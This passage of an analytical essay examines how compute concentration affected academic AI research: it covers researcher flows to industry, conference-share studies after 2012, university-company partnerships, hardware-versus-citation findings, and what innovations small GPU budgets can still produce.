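Only a minority of researchers who leave for industry seem to return to universities. About 70% of the leavers in Akcigit and colleagues' data were still in industry five years later, so at most about 30% could have been back at a university. At that rate, no more than about 120 of the roughly 400 researchers who left in 2021 would be back after five years. The 2021 preprint by Jurowetzki and colleagues tracked moves in both directions and found a growing net flow towards industry. In 2022, 7% of new computing faculty came from industry, which also suggests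 that some researchers return, but some of these hires may never have held an academic job before.

The researchers who return from industry to academia may not be the ones with the most new knowledge to share. Miserocchi and colleagues found that company researchers who published were more likely to move to academia the following year than those who did not. Universities look for recent papers when they hire, and a researcher who has spent five years on a secret model may have none. That researcher may still know things that nobody at a university knows, whereas academics could already read much of what the published researchers had learned.

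## Which universities and researchers stayed competitive

Some universities were much better placed than others to deal with the compute gap. After 2012, a few dozen highly ranked universities increased their presence at the leading AI conferences, often in collaboration with companies, while many lower-ranked universities became less prominent there. Yet among published papers, those that used a lot of hardware attracted only slightly more attention than those that used little.

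### Gains and losses after 2012

To measure how universities fared, Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, collected 171,394 papers published at 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten were AI conferences. The other 47 covered fields such as mobile computing, algorithms and human–computer interaction, which deep learning had affected much less.

Ahmed and Wahed treated AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest as a shock that nobody had prepared for. If some universities had seen deep learning coming and hired for it, part of the difference between the years before and after 2012 would come from changes that began before AlexNet's win.

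They also needed to estimate what would have happened without the shock, since conferences in every field grew and companies' publishing habits changed for many reasons. A program first looked for trends that the 47 other conferences had in common. It measured how closely each AI conference had followed those trends before 2012, then extended them to 2019 to predict how many papers a group of universities or companies would otherwise have published there. The estimated effect is

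papers the group published at an AI conference − papers predicted from the other conferences

If top universities were predicted to publish 200 papers at a computer vision conference in one year and published 240, the effect for that year would be 40. The estimates also adjust for the total number of papers at each conference, so they mostly show which groups' share of papers grew as AI conferences expanded. A group could publish fewer papers than predicted and still publish more than it had in 2011.

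The table gives the average effect per conference and year. The companies are the 46 technology firms in the Fortune Global 500, a list of the world's largest companies. The university ranks come from the QS World University Rankings. The first count credits a paper in full to every group with at least one author on it. The second divides each paper among its authors and their employers.

| Group | Effect, papers counted in full | Effect, papers divided among authors |
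|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (not significant) | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (not significant) | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

Universities ranked 51–200 appeared on about as many papers as predicted in the first count but supplied a noticeably smaller share of the authors in the second, probably because more of their papers had co-authors from companies or higher-ranked universities. The first count's estimates are also imprecise. For universities ranked 101–200, the 95% range runs from about 11 papers fewer than predicted to 11 more.

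These losses are hard to express as percentages. Ahmed and Wahed put the loss for universities ranked 301–500 at 25%, measured against the group's average of 22 papers per conference per year. But that average covers all 57 conferences since 2000, and the AI conferences had probably grown much larger than average by the end of the period, so the true percentage is likely smaller.

The general pattern held up in several checks. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect on large technology companies' papers at two software engineering conferences, which deep learning should not have changed much. They also found no effect for these companies when they set the date of the shock to 2009. When they used the 2011 QS ranking, which was too early to reflect success in deep learning, the top 50 universities gained 36.9 papers and those ranked 201–300 lost 13.9. The size of the gain at the top is less certain,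 because it was only 19.0 papers with the US News ranking.

Even with these checks, the comparison may overstate companies' gains in AI. Companies that moved researchers into AI may have published less in other fields, which would lower the predictions. Ahmed and Wahed acknowledge this problem for companies, and it could also apply to top universities.

Other counts show how few universities dominate. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) reports that 82% of the university-affiliated machine-learning papers in its sample came from the QS top 50. Ahmed and Wahed found that historically Black colleges and universities in the United States had 260 papers at top AI conferences over two decades, while institutions that serve many Hispanic students had 2,913. Microsoft alone had 3,302. The 2012 shock had no clear effect on the historically Black institutions, perhaps because they already published so few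 papers.

### Whether compute was the cause

Deep learning raised the value of compute, data and people who knew how to train neural networks, all at about the same time. A comparison with other conferences cannot separate the effects of the three, so Ahmed and Wahed ran two more tests to find out whether compute was responsible.

In the first, they used OpenAI's estimates of the compute used for each year's best-known AI models to check which groups published more as compute rose. After 2012, an increase of one standard deviation in compute was associated with 29 more papers per conference each year for companies, but only four more for the top 50 universities. The relationship was slightly negative for universities ranked below 100.

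This is what one would expect if compute caused the split, but it is weak evidence. The series has one value per year, the same for every university, so it does not show how much compute each one had. Company salaries and hiring were rising in the same years and could produce a similar result. The series also climbs so steeply that 2019 makes up about 85% of the 20-year total, so the estimates depend heavily on that year.

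Ahmed and Wahed compared the words used in abstracts from AAAI, a leading AI conference, between 2012 and 2018. Large technology companies and top universities mentioned GPUs more often than universities ranked 301–500. The lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods, such as support vector machines, and about the cost of computation. These differences could reflect a lack of GPUs or a lack of researchers who knew deep learning.

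The timing is better evidence that compute was the main obstacle. Large technology companies' gain was small until 2014, became clear from 2016 and reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019. Ahmed and Wahed cite an OpenAI analysis, which found that few researchers trained models on GPUs before 2014 and that using 10 to 100 of them became common only in the following two years. A lack of know-how should have mattered less as courses and free software spread, yet the gap widened as experiments grew. But companies were also hiring more AI professors in those years, which would have had much the same effect.

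Compute alone doesn't explain the success of the top universities as easily. They gained nearly as many papers as the large technology companies without comparable clusters. Ahmed and Wahed point to the universities' trained scientists, who had practical knowledge of deep learning that was hard to learn from papers. The price of hardware is unlikely to have kept many universities out in the early years, since AlexNet needed only two gaming cards. Even in 2024, a machine with four RTX 3090s cost about $13,000. A university ranked 250th in the world could usually have afforded one, but it may have had no professor who could teach students to use it well.

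Private data probably explains companies' advantage over universities better than it explains the differences between universities. No university owned a search engine or a social network, and the standard academic datasets were open to all. Most plausibly, universities were first separated by their expertise, and compute became more important from about 2016. Testing this would require records of the GPUs at universities of similar rank, which Ahmed and Wahed did not have.

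By 2021 many researchers felt held back by a lack of compute. In July of that year, Lee, Puerto and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, and received 312 replies (*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, 2023). Of these respondents, 57.4% said that in the past year a lack of compute had stopped them from running experiments important to one of their projects. About a third thought other researchers would often or always have valued their work more if they had had more compute.

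Access to GPUs varied greatly within both universities and companies. Of the 229 people who told Lee and colleagues how many GPUs they could use, 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen had more than 100 each, and together held 85.6% of all the GPUs reported. Researchers at large companies reported the most GPUs on average, but the differences between pairs of groups, such as professors and large-company researchers, were not statistically significant. The totals are rough, because some respondents may have counted a whole shared cluster and others only their usual share of one.

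Khandelwal and colleagues heard similar contrasts from academics in 2024. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop with four RTX 3090s. A Swiss researcher expected universities there to share 10,000 H100s through a national programme. A respondent in Oman said that GPUs were hard to find in the Middle East. For these three people, access to compute depended more on country and type of institution than the average gap between universities and companies would suggest.

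### Partnerships with companies

A university without a large cluster could work with a company that had one. Ahmed and Wahed found that companies increased their presence at AI conferences mainly through papers written jointly with universities. These papers exceeded the predicted number by about 41 per conference per year, compared with about 8 for papers written only by company researchers.

Most of the growth in joint work went to the top universities. Joint papers with the top 50 rose by 26.2 per conference and year, compared with 8.0 for universities ranked 51–100 and 4.1 for those ranked 301–500. These figures can be combined with the overall effects in the table to estimate how each group's other papers changed:

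top 50: 40.2 − 26.2 = 14.0 more papers without a company

ranked 301–500: −5.6 − 4.1 = 9.7 fewer papers without a company

The estimates suggest that about two-thirds of the top universities' gain came from papers written with companies, and that these universities would have gained even without those papers. The share is only approximate because each number comes from a separate estimate. Lower-ranked universities also published more papers with companies, but not enough to make up for the decline in their other work.

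Some joint papers may involve little cooperation between institutions. Ahmed and Wahed chose a database that records several employers for one author, and their first count gives each employer full credit for a paper. A professor who works mainly at a company but keeps a university post could therefore produce "joint" papers alone. In Gofman and Jin's data, about a third of the AI professors who left for industry had kept a university post. Part of top universities' measured success may come from people who now spend much of their time at companies.

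Companies seem to have chosen partners that were already influential. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that 60% of AI papers with a company author also had an author from an educational institution. Among these institutions, average citations rose steadily with how much they worked with companies. The top partners were elite American universities, which tended to work on a relatively narrow range of topics. Partnerships could have raised citations by giving universities compute and data, or companies may have picked the strongest groups. Probably both happened, which would have allowed an early lead to grow.

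The companies and universities that collaborate most on AI research are no longer only American. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted joint papers at leading AI conferences and found that Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba, both based in China, had published the most. Zhejiang University had the most among universities, although it seldom worked with Microsoft. These results suggest that China is ahead of the United States in cooperation between companies and universities on AI, although earlier research had found that it lagged behind in such cooperation.

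Company funding is another form of partnership. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) used the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences to identify their funders. The share of papers that acknowledged company money rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The true share is probably higher, because researchers sometimes forget to mention funding. Some companies also provide computing time or access to models.

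Papers with company funding had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no recorded funding. However, companies may have funded researchers whose work would have attracted attention anyway. Funding type accounts for less than 2% of the variation in citations. Gnewuch and colleagues write that it accounts for 13.3%, but the correlation they report is 0.133, and the share of variation is the square of the correlation.

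Their figures for highly cited papers also exaggerate the advantage of company-funded research. They report that 12% of company-funded papers had high impact, against 4% of publicly funded and 2% of unfunded ones. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. (A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each.) A company-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as high impact, while a publicly funded one needed 893. The h-index also tends to grow more slowly than the number of papers, so the much larger publicly funded group would have a lower percentage even if its papers were just as good.

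Gnewuch and colleagues conclude that company-funded research is insular because it cites other company-funded work about two percentage points more than average, although papers with public funding and papers with no funding favoured their own groups even more. The study does not break its results down by university rank, so it shows that company funding was associated with more attention, but not which universities received it.

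### Where research money went

A university that cannot find a company partner needs grants to buy equipment and pay students, and spending from outside funds has recently become more concentrated. Allen and Taufer report that research spending at the 90th percentile of US computing departments rose from $28.5 million in 2024 to $45.5 million in 2025, but hardly changed at the 10th and 25th percentiles.

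The figures come from the Computing Research Association, which followed the same 57 departments from 2020 to 2025. In a group this small, the 90th percentile is close to the sixth- or seventh-largest budget, and a few very large grants can shift it substantially. The 60% jump may therefore overstate the general trend at the top. But spending levels clearly differed among the 93 US departments that reported them for 2025. The 90th percentile was $36.8 million, about ten times the 25th percentile of $3.6 million.

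Much of this difference comes from department size. Median spending was $3.25 million in departments with up to 25 tenured or tenure-track professors, $10.8 million in those with 26 to 50, and $20.6 million in those with 51 to 75. If a typical department is near the middle of its range, that is roughly $250,000, $285,000 and $330,000 per professor, so spending per professor is much more equal than total spending. A large department still has an advantage in buying a cluster, because many groups can share the cost and the technical staff, and one group can use the machines while another writes up its results.

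Spending on computing research also varied by location. Allen and Taufer compared 146 R1 universities, the US category for those that do the most research. In the 2024 fiscal year, median spending was $6.1 million in states that belong to EPSCoR, a federal programme to strengthen research in places that win few grants, and $14.9 million in other states. Even on shared national systems, researchers at R1 universities used about three-quarters of the computing time between 2014 and 2023.

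Allen and Taufer describe how such advantages can reinforce themselves. A well-funded university can employ people to prepare proposals, promise its own money toward a project and give professors time off from teaching. This helps it win grants, which pay for more of this support. Short deadlines increase the advantage. In March 2026, for example, the US Department of Energy invited proposals for $293 million in AI-for-science funding, with the first deadline about six weeks later. A university with an established team could respond in time, while one that still had to find partners might not.

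The spending figures cannot show that compute itself became more concentrated, because they cover all computing research and a department can spend its grants on students and salaries instead of GPUs. But a university with a large research budget can pay for expertise or compute, whichever it lacks.

### Whether more hardware brought more influence

Two large studies found a positive but modest relationship between the compute a paper used and its influence, which suggests that compute was not decisive within academic research.

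*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* covers 5,889 papers on foundation models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median GPU count was four, and GPU count was only modestly related to citations. Total computing speed was more strongly related, and institutions with faster hardware tended to produce work that was cited more. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of hardware from other differences between institutions, such as reputation, experience and well-known co-authors.

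The study also compared accepted papers with 613 rejected or withdrawn submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The unsuccessful papers used fewer GPUs on average and had smaller teams, but the two groups overlapped almost completely. The study's introduction links GPU access to acceptance at all eight conferences, but the evidence comes from ICLR alone, the only one that publishes its rejected papers.

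Poor disclosure makes all these results uncertain, and the study's software missed many of the GPU counts that papers did give. In 312 papers by survey participants, human readers found GPU counts in 172, while the software found them in only 116. The software also found GPU counts more than twice as often in these papers as in papers generally, so the survey's 229 respondents may not be typical.

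Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined a narrower field in more detail. They collected 13,921 papers from the three leading NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025. For the 5,360 papers that named both the type and number of GPUs, they calculated

hardware capability = number of GPUs × top speed of each GPU

These figures count only the most powerful machine described in each paper. The median speed rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, about as fast as four A100 GPUs. This growth came mostly from newer chips and from machines with three to eight GPUs. In 2025, only 11.7% of the papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more.

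Each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84–90% of total hardware capability, but only 27–32% of citations and 20–33% of paper awards. Chen and colleagues conclude that hardware was far more concentrated than influence. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because they selected the top fifth by hardware, which maximizes its share of hardware. Citations are also very unequal (in the study of foundation model papers, the median was 8 and the mean was 40), but the most cited papers are often not the ones with the most hardware. A better reading is that the top fifth by hardware received about one and a half times as many citations as its share of papers would predict.

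Chen and colleagues then compared papers from the same year and conference, adjusting for topic, team size and the number of institutions involved. They ranked each paper's citations against those of others on the same topic from the same year, on a scale from 0 to 100. Using 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023, they estimated

difference in citation percentile ≈ 3.52 × log₁₀(ratio of hardware capability)

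Ten times as much hardware was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points (95% range 1.3 to 5.8), for example from the 50th percentile to between the 53rd and 54th. Replacing four RTX 3090s with four A100s, which are nominally more than four times as fast, would be associated with a rise of about 2.3 points. Adding hardware to the statistical model increased the share of variation between papers that it explained by less than half a percentage point. When the team used a broader ranking that compares papers across a whole research field, the estimate fell to 1.3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

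Hardware seems to matter more for the most successful papers. Ten times the hardware capability was associated with a 3.8-percentage-point higher chance of a paper being among the 10% most cited, an increase of more than a third over the average paper's chance of about 10%. It was also associated with 61% more citations on average, though a few very highly cited papers can strongly influence that figure. So a group with a few GPUs could expect its typical paper to be cited about as often as anyone else's, but was less likely to produce a very highly cited one.

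None of this shows that adding GPUs to a project would increase its citations, because well-known groups often have better hardware and would attract attention anyway. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the authors' past citations and similar measures of standing, the estimate fell only from 3.1 to 2.7 points in a slightly smaller sample, so reputation of this kind does not explain most of the estimate. Their data also omit how long experiments ran, so four GPUs used for an afternoon count the same as four used for three months. A researcher who paid to use a company's model over the internet may have relied on a huge cluster but had no GPUs to report.

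### How both findings can be true

Ahmed and Wahed found that many universities lost ground after deep learning arrived, while the later studies found that hardware made little difference to a paper's citations. Both findings can be true because Ahmed and Wahed counted who published at leading conferences, whereas the citation studies compared papers already published there.

Conference selection can hide the advantage of having more GPUs. Suppose each project's idea scores from 1 to 10, with every score equally likely. A group with few GPUs gets 4 points for its experiments, and a group with many gets 7. A conference accepts any paper whose total is at least 10, and citations depend on that total.

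| | Few GPUs | Many GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Idea score needed for acceptance | 6 | 3 |
| Share of projects accepted | 50% | 80% |
| Average idea score of accepted papers | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Average total of accepted papers | 12.0 | 13.5 |

The real advantage of having many GPUs is 3 points, but it appears to be only 1.5 among accepted papers. The group with few GPUs publishes fewer papers, and its accepted papers have better ideas that make up for smaller experiments. Someone who looked only at accepted papers would miss the failed projects and underestimate the value of hardware.

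This selection probably happens mostly before researchers write anything, when they drop projects that need too much compute. Accepted and rejected papers at ICLR used similar hardware, which suggests that reviewers are not the main cause. In Lee and colleagues' survey, a majority had been unable to run important experiments. Gelles and colleagues report that in the CSET survey a year later, only 43% of respondents said they had never turned down a project for lack of compute in the previous two years. A study of published papers cannot include projects that nobody started. If a researcher replaced one with a smaller project that did well, the data would include only the successful paper that used four GPUs.

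Chen and colleagues' main estimate compares papers only with others on the same topic, which can hide another part of the advantage of powerful hardware. They found the most powerful hardware in papers on AI agents, programming models and language modelling, and the least powerful in papers on older subjects such as syntax and sentiment analysis. If a large cluster let a group move from syntax to language modelling, where papers might attract more citations, the estimate would not include that benefit. Comparing papers within topics is still reasonable, because otherwise a popular topic could make hardware look more useful than it is.

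Citations also measure attention from researchers who publish, not influence on frontier models. A company can adopt a method from a university paper without citing it, especially if it keeps its training methods secret. Some papers may collect hundreds of citations from academics without changing how any company builds its models. Companies have also released some of their most important results outside conferences. Gnewuch and colleagues mention the reports on Meta's LLaMA and OpenAI's GPT-4, neither of which would appear in a comparison of conference papers.

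Very few of the papers in these studies used hundreds or thousands of GPUs, so the estimates mostly compare small servers with larger ones. They are fairly good evidence that a researcher with four GPUs could still write papers that other academics read and cite, but poor evidence of how much that researcher could affect a frontier model. Measuring that effect would require tracing the methods in such models back to their sources, and the companies that build them publish too little to make this possible.

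## What can still be discovered with a few GPUs

Academics with a few GPUs can still write papers that other academics cite, but it is harder to tell whether their ideas reach leading models, because most developers keep their methods secret. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek are partial exceptions. They described how they trained Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models from 2024, in enough detail for outsiders to look up the papers behind many of the methods.

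### Where the methods in two leading models came from

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) traced 36 pre-training innovations, from the transformer to techniques for splitting one model among thousands of chips. For each, Barnett added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and, where possible, worked out the combined top speed of the chips. Barnett wanted to learn whether a legal limit on compute, which would restrict researchers much as a university's budget does, would stop people from finding better methods.

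About half of the innovations needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train its 2019 language model GPT-2, and about half needed no more than eight H100 GPUs. The hardware figure is less certain because Barnett could determine the hardware for only 23 innovations, 14 of which used no more computing speed than eight H100s provide. Ten of the 13 innovations with unknown hardware took more than 10^22 FLOP, so most of those 13 probably ran on bigger machines, and the true share may be somewhat below half.

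Small experiments were not necessarily run at universities. Barnett attributes 29 of the 36 innovations to companies and seven to academic teams. An earlier count, *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023), compared companies only with one another and found that the ten largest documented language models used Google's innovations most often.

The experiments also grew. Excluding innovations that took almost no compute, the FLOP used to develop an innovation rose by a factor of 2.5 a year (95% range 1.9 to 3.4), and the computing speed of the hardware rose by a factor of 2.1 (1.4 to 2.8). Barnett estimates that computing speed per dollar improved about 30% a year, so the cost of these experiments nearly doubled annually. The leading training runs grew faster, about fivefold a year, so an experiment big enough to introduce a useful method became smaller relative to a frontier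 model, even as it became harder for a university to afford.

### How long the experiments take on eight H100s

A server with eight H100s is near the upper end of what one academic group might own. Barnett counts an H100 as about 10^15 FLOP/s at top speed. If a training run achieves 40% of that, the server's useful speed is

8 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s

Dividing the compute of an experiment by this speed gives the time it would take. The original transformer paper's experiments, including the variants its team trained for comparison, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP:

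4 × 10^19 ÷ 3.2 × 10^15 = 12,500 seconds ≈ 3.5 hours

Google's researchers used eight P100s, a much older chip. Together, these had about 1% of the top speed of eight H100s. The table gives the same calculation for six of the seven academic innovations and for the median innovation that Barnett projects for 2028. The seventh academic innovation, a 2014 method of dividing work within a GPU, took almost no compute.

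| Innovation | What it does | Compute in the original paper (FLOP) | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, 2015 | Splits text into common words and parts of words | 9 × 10^18 | 47 minutes |
| AdamW, 2017 | Decides how far to shift each weight during training | 1.8 × 10^19 | 1.5 hours |
| RMSNorm, 2019 | Keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 12 hours |
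| FlashAttention, 2022 | Speeds up the transformer's central calculation | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.2 days |
| Context parallelism, 2023 | Divides a very long text among many chips | 9.7 × 10^20 | 3.5 days |
| Finishing training on high-quality data, 2024 | Improves a model in the last part of pre-training | 1.3 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| Projected median for 2028 | – | 10^24 | 10 years |

The computing time for context parallelism is misleading because its inventors needed many chips at once to show that the method could divide work among them. Their hardware was as fast as about 400 H100s. Nine other innovations took almost no compute, but several of these also required large clusters. One technique for splitting models needed hardware equal to about 480 H100s, though only for a few training steps. A group with eight GPUs can't test such methods properly, however long it runs them.

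The 2024 entry is also less typical of university work than its academic label suggests. It comes from DataComp-LM, a project whose many authors included researchers at Apple and Toyota as well as universities.

Counting only arithmetic, eight H100s could repeat the experiments for nine of the ten innovations from before 2022 within a month, five of the nine from 2022 and 2023, and one of the eight from 2024. These counts leave out innovations that took almost no compute. The drop probably overstates how much small groups have lost, because part of it comes from how Barnett chose the innovations. Five of the eight from 2024 came from DeepSeek and two from Meta, the developers of the two models. Both companies had large clusters and good reason to test their own methods on big models before relying on them. A test using less compute might have been enough to show that some of the ideas worked.

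The projection for 2028 has the same weakness, and small differences in the growth rate change it a lot. Over four years, Barnett's range of rates gives a 12-fold to 130-fold increase in compute. If the projection is right, eight H100s would be far too slow for the median experiment. If computing speed per dollar kept rising by about 30% a year, a server bought in 2028 would be about three times as fast as one bought for the same money in 2024, but would still need about three and a half years to run it. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, the hardware Barnett projects for the median innovation that year, would need about a month.

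### What the published figures leave out

Barnett counts only the experiments that researchers reported, so failed attempts and early trials are missing. If these took ten times as much compute as the published experiments, the FlashAttention project would have taken eight H100s about 25 days instead of two, which is still feasible for a university. At the same ratio, the 15 months in the table would become nearly 14 years.

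The figures also leave out most later work to check that a method works in larger models. These checks can take a lot of compute, as they did for two methods in the list. Fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text, took 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP in the original paper, and DeepSeek then used another 8.6 × 10^22 in its own tests. Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at a time, took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP at Meta and 1.7 × 10^23 at DeepSeek. A university group often has enough compute to propose a method, but the method's influence on frontier models may depend on whether a company thinks it is worth testing.

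Other omissions make small compute budgets look worse than they are. Barnett measured the compute researchers used, which can be much more than they needed. People with less compute would presumably run smaller tests, stop unpromising ones earlier and choose questions that suit their machines. Barnett also left out post-training (the stages after pre-training), where experiments have usually needed less compute. Innovations at companies that publish little are missing too, and outsiders don't know how much compute those took.

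FlashAttention, by five researchers at Stanford and the University at Buffalo, shows how a small group can avoid most of the cost of large-scale testing. A transformer compares each token with the others, which produces a large table of intermediate results. Ordinary software wrote this table to the GPU's main memory and read it back. FlashAttention does the calculation in blocks small enough for the chip's faster memory, so it never has to store the whole table. Because the result is mathematically the same, a company that adopts the method must check that it is fast and reliable on its own machines, but doesn't have to test whether it makes a larger model worse. The experiments ran on hardware about as fast as two or three H100s, and Meta used the method for its Llama models.

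### Why the transformer's advantage grew with compute

Most new methods change what a model learns, and an improvement in a small model may be larger, smaller or absent in a big one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing transformers with LSTMs, the most common design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can look back directly at any earlier token in its input.

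The team, mostly at MIT, trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights for transformers and about 20 million for LSTMs. They measured the loss, which shows how badly a model predicts the next token. Some of the loss is unavoidable because nobody could predict text perfectly, and the team estimated this part at 1.9. The rest fell steadily as compute rose, along the curve

loss − 1.9 = A × compute^(−α)

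A sets the height of the curve and α sets how fast the loss falls. The team found an α of 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. To bring the avoidable loss down to 3.4, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer. To bring it down to 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. The two values of α imply that each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4:

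10^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1) ≈ 2.4

Extended to the amounts of compute common in 2017, the curves give an advantage of about 77 times.

Gundlach and colleagues also built a transformer without several improvements made after 2017, such as RMSNorm. It needed somewhat more compute than a modern transformer, but its α was 0.089, so the gap hardly changed with size. A group with a few GPUs could therefore have measured the value of those improvements fairly well.

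The largest gains in training efficiency came from changes whose value grew with compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 compute levels, better methods made training 3,360 times as efficient as it was with an LSTM. Two changes account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally: the switch to transformers and a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of data. At the scale of their smallest comparisons, all the improvements together made training less than 100 times as efficient. Companies with large clusters have therefore gained more from new methods than universities have, even when the methods were public.

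The total is much less certain than the measurements. If the difference between the two values of α were 25% larger or smaller, the estimate could be anywhere from about 500 to 36,000, and a less cautious assumption makes the range even wider. The team also admits that researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so LSTMs might do better with equal effort.

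Even well-funded researchers can draw the wrong conclusion from small models. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan advised developers with more compute to spend most of it on larger models and relatively little on more data. In 2022 the DeepMind team that built the language model Chinchilla found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Barnett estimates that their experiments took about 10^23 FLOP, or just over a year on eight H100s. Later work traced the 2020 error to several causes, including the small size of the models in the study.

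### What small experiments can miss

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some ideas may make small models worse but large ones better. A group with a few GPUs would abandon such an idea. The transformer, by contrast, clearly beat the LSTM in the smallest models. Its inventors found it with eight GPUs, though they could not have known how large its advantage would become.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that more compute also makes good ideas easier to recognise. Researchers will notice a method that makes training 100 times as efficient even if they implement it badly, but one poor setting can hide a 20% gain. The piece adds that the benefit of mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each token, probably also grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues had counted it as a constant twofold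 gain.

Research on optimisers illustrates the problem with small gains. An optimiser is the rule that decides how to shift a model's weights during training, and AdamW has long been the standard. Several papers reported new optimisers that trained models up to twice as fast. Four Stanford researchers tested ten alternatives in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025). They found that just choosing a better learning rate, which sets the size of each shift, could make a commonly used version of AdamW twice as fast. Many of the reported gains had come from comparing a well-adjusted new method with a badly adjusted old one.

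The best alternative optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW for models with 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. Even a 1.1-fold speedup could save a company a lot of money on a large run, if it held up. But a researcher who tested only the small models would expect to save nearly 30% of the training time (1 − 1 ÷ 1.4), when the saving on the larger models was about 9%.

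The available hardware can also influence which method seems best. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared many of the same optimisers but ranked them differently. Its team tuned mostly on models with 124 and 210 million weights and reused the settings on larger ones. Wen and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update to its weights. They used 128 of Google's TPU chips, which together are about as fast as 12 H100s but work efficiently only with large batches. The other team apparently used one to eight H100s, on which smaller batches are practical. Neither team had a large cluster, and each may have found the best optimiser for its own conditions.

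Experiments on training data can give results with small models that reverse with larger ones. Developers usually filter the web text they train on to remove repetitive or badly written pages. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five standard filters to a random sample of web text with about 670 million tokens. The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of it. Most of the filters helped a model with 15 million weights, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. But models with 330 million weights or more eventually did best on the unfiltered text. They even benefited from extra pages whose words the team had put in random order.

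The three Stanford researchers did not have enough compute to train on the whole web. They shrank the dataset along with the models, so that a small model could pass over its data many times, as a future giant model might have to do with the entire web. For example, after about 11 billion tokens of training, a model with 330 million weights did better with most of the shuffled pages included. By the 6 × weights × tokens rule, that takes 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or about two hours on eight H100s. The full study needed many such runs and some much larger models, but the method let a university team study conditions that no company had yet reached.

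Mohri and colleagues then extrapolated to a real collection of 240 trillion tokens and estimated that unfiltered text could become the better choice at about 10^30 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. So the advice from small experiments to filter the data may still be right for today's largest models. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a more gradual shift towards less filtering. On one dataset, the best policy moved from keeping the top 3% of documents towards keeping the top 10% as compute rose to 10^23 FLOP.

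Small experiments remain useful for many choices between datasets. *DataDecide* (2025) trained models on 25 collections of text and tested whether results at 150 million weights predicted results at 1 billion. In about 80% of pairs, the collection that did better at the smaller size also did better at the larger one. That is accurate enough to discard weak options with little compute, but the test covered less than a sevenfold increase in size, and frontier models are far larger than 1 billion weights.

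This uncertainty also applies to estimates of past progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of different years. At 10^19 FLOP, less than an hour on eight H100s, better data made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Patel and Han warn that their runs were too small to show many of the gains from better models, some of which mainly make very large runs possible. Results from Mohri and colleagues suggest that part of the benefit of cleaner data might also shrink in larger models. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to what mattered most at the frontier, though it is a good guide to what helps someone with a few GPUs.

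### Research on models that companies have already trained

To study an open-weight model, researchers mainly need enough memory to hold its weights. At the usual 2 bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes and fits on one RTX 3090, while one with 70 billion takes 140 gigabytes and needs at least two 80-gigabyte H100s. Rounding the weights to half a byte each reduces the larger model to 35 gigabytes, usually with some loss of accuracy. Training a model takes more memory than running it.

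CSET examined how researchers use such models in *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025). Its team found 258 papers that depended on access to the weights and sorted the work into types. Five types were impossible without the weights:

- continuing a model's pre-training on new text
- compressing it
- combining it with other models
- changing its design
- measuring how well it runs on particular hardware

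Two more types of research, fine-tuning a model and examining its internal workings, usually required the model's weights, because companies allowed outsiders to do only limited forms of either on closed models. The only type that worked equally well with closed models was prompting, or giving a model inputs and studying its outputs.

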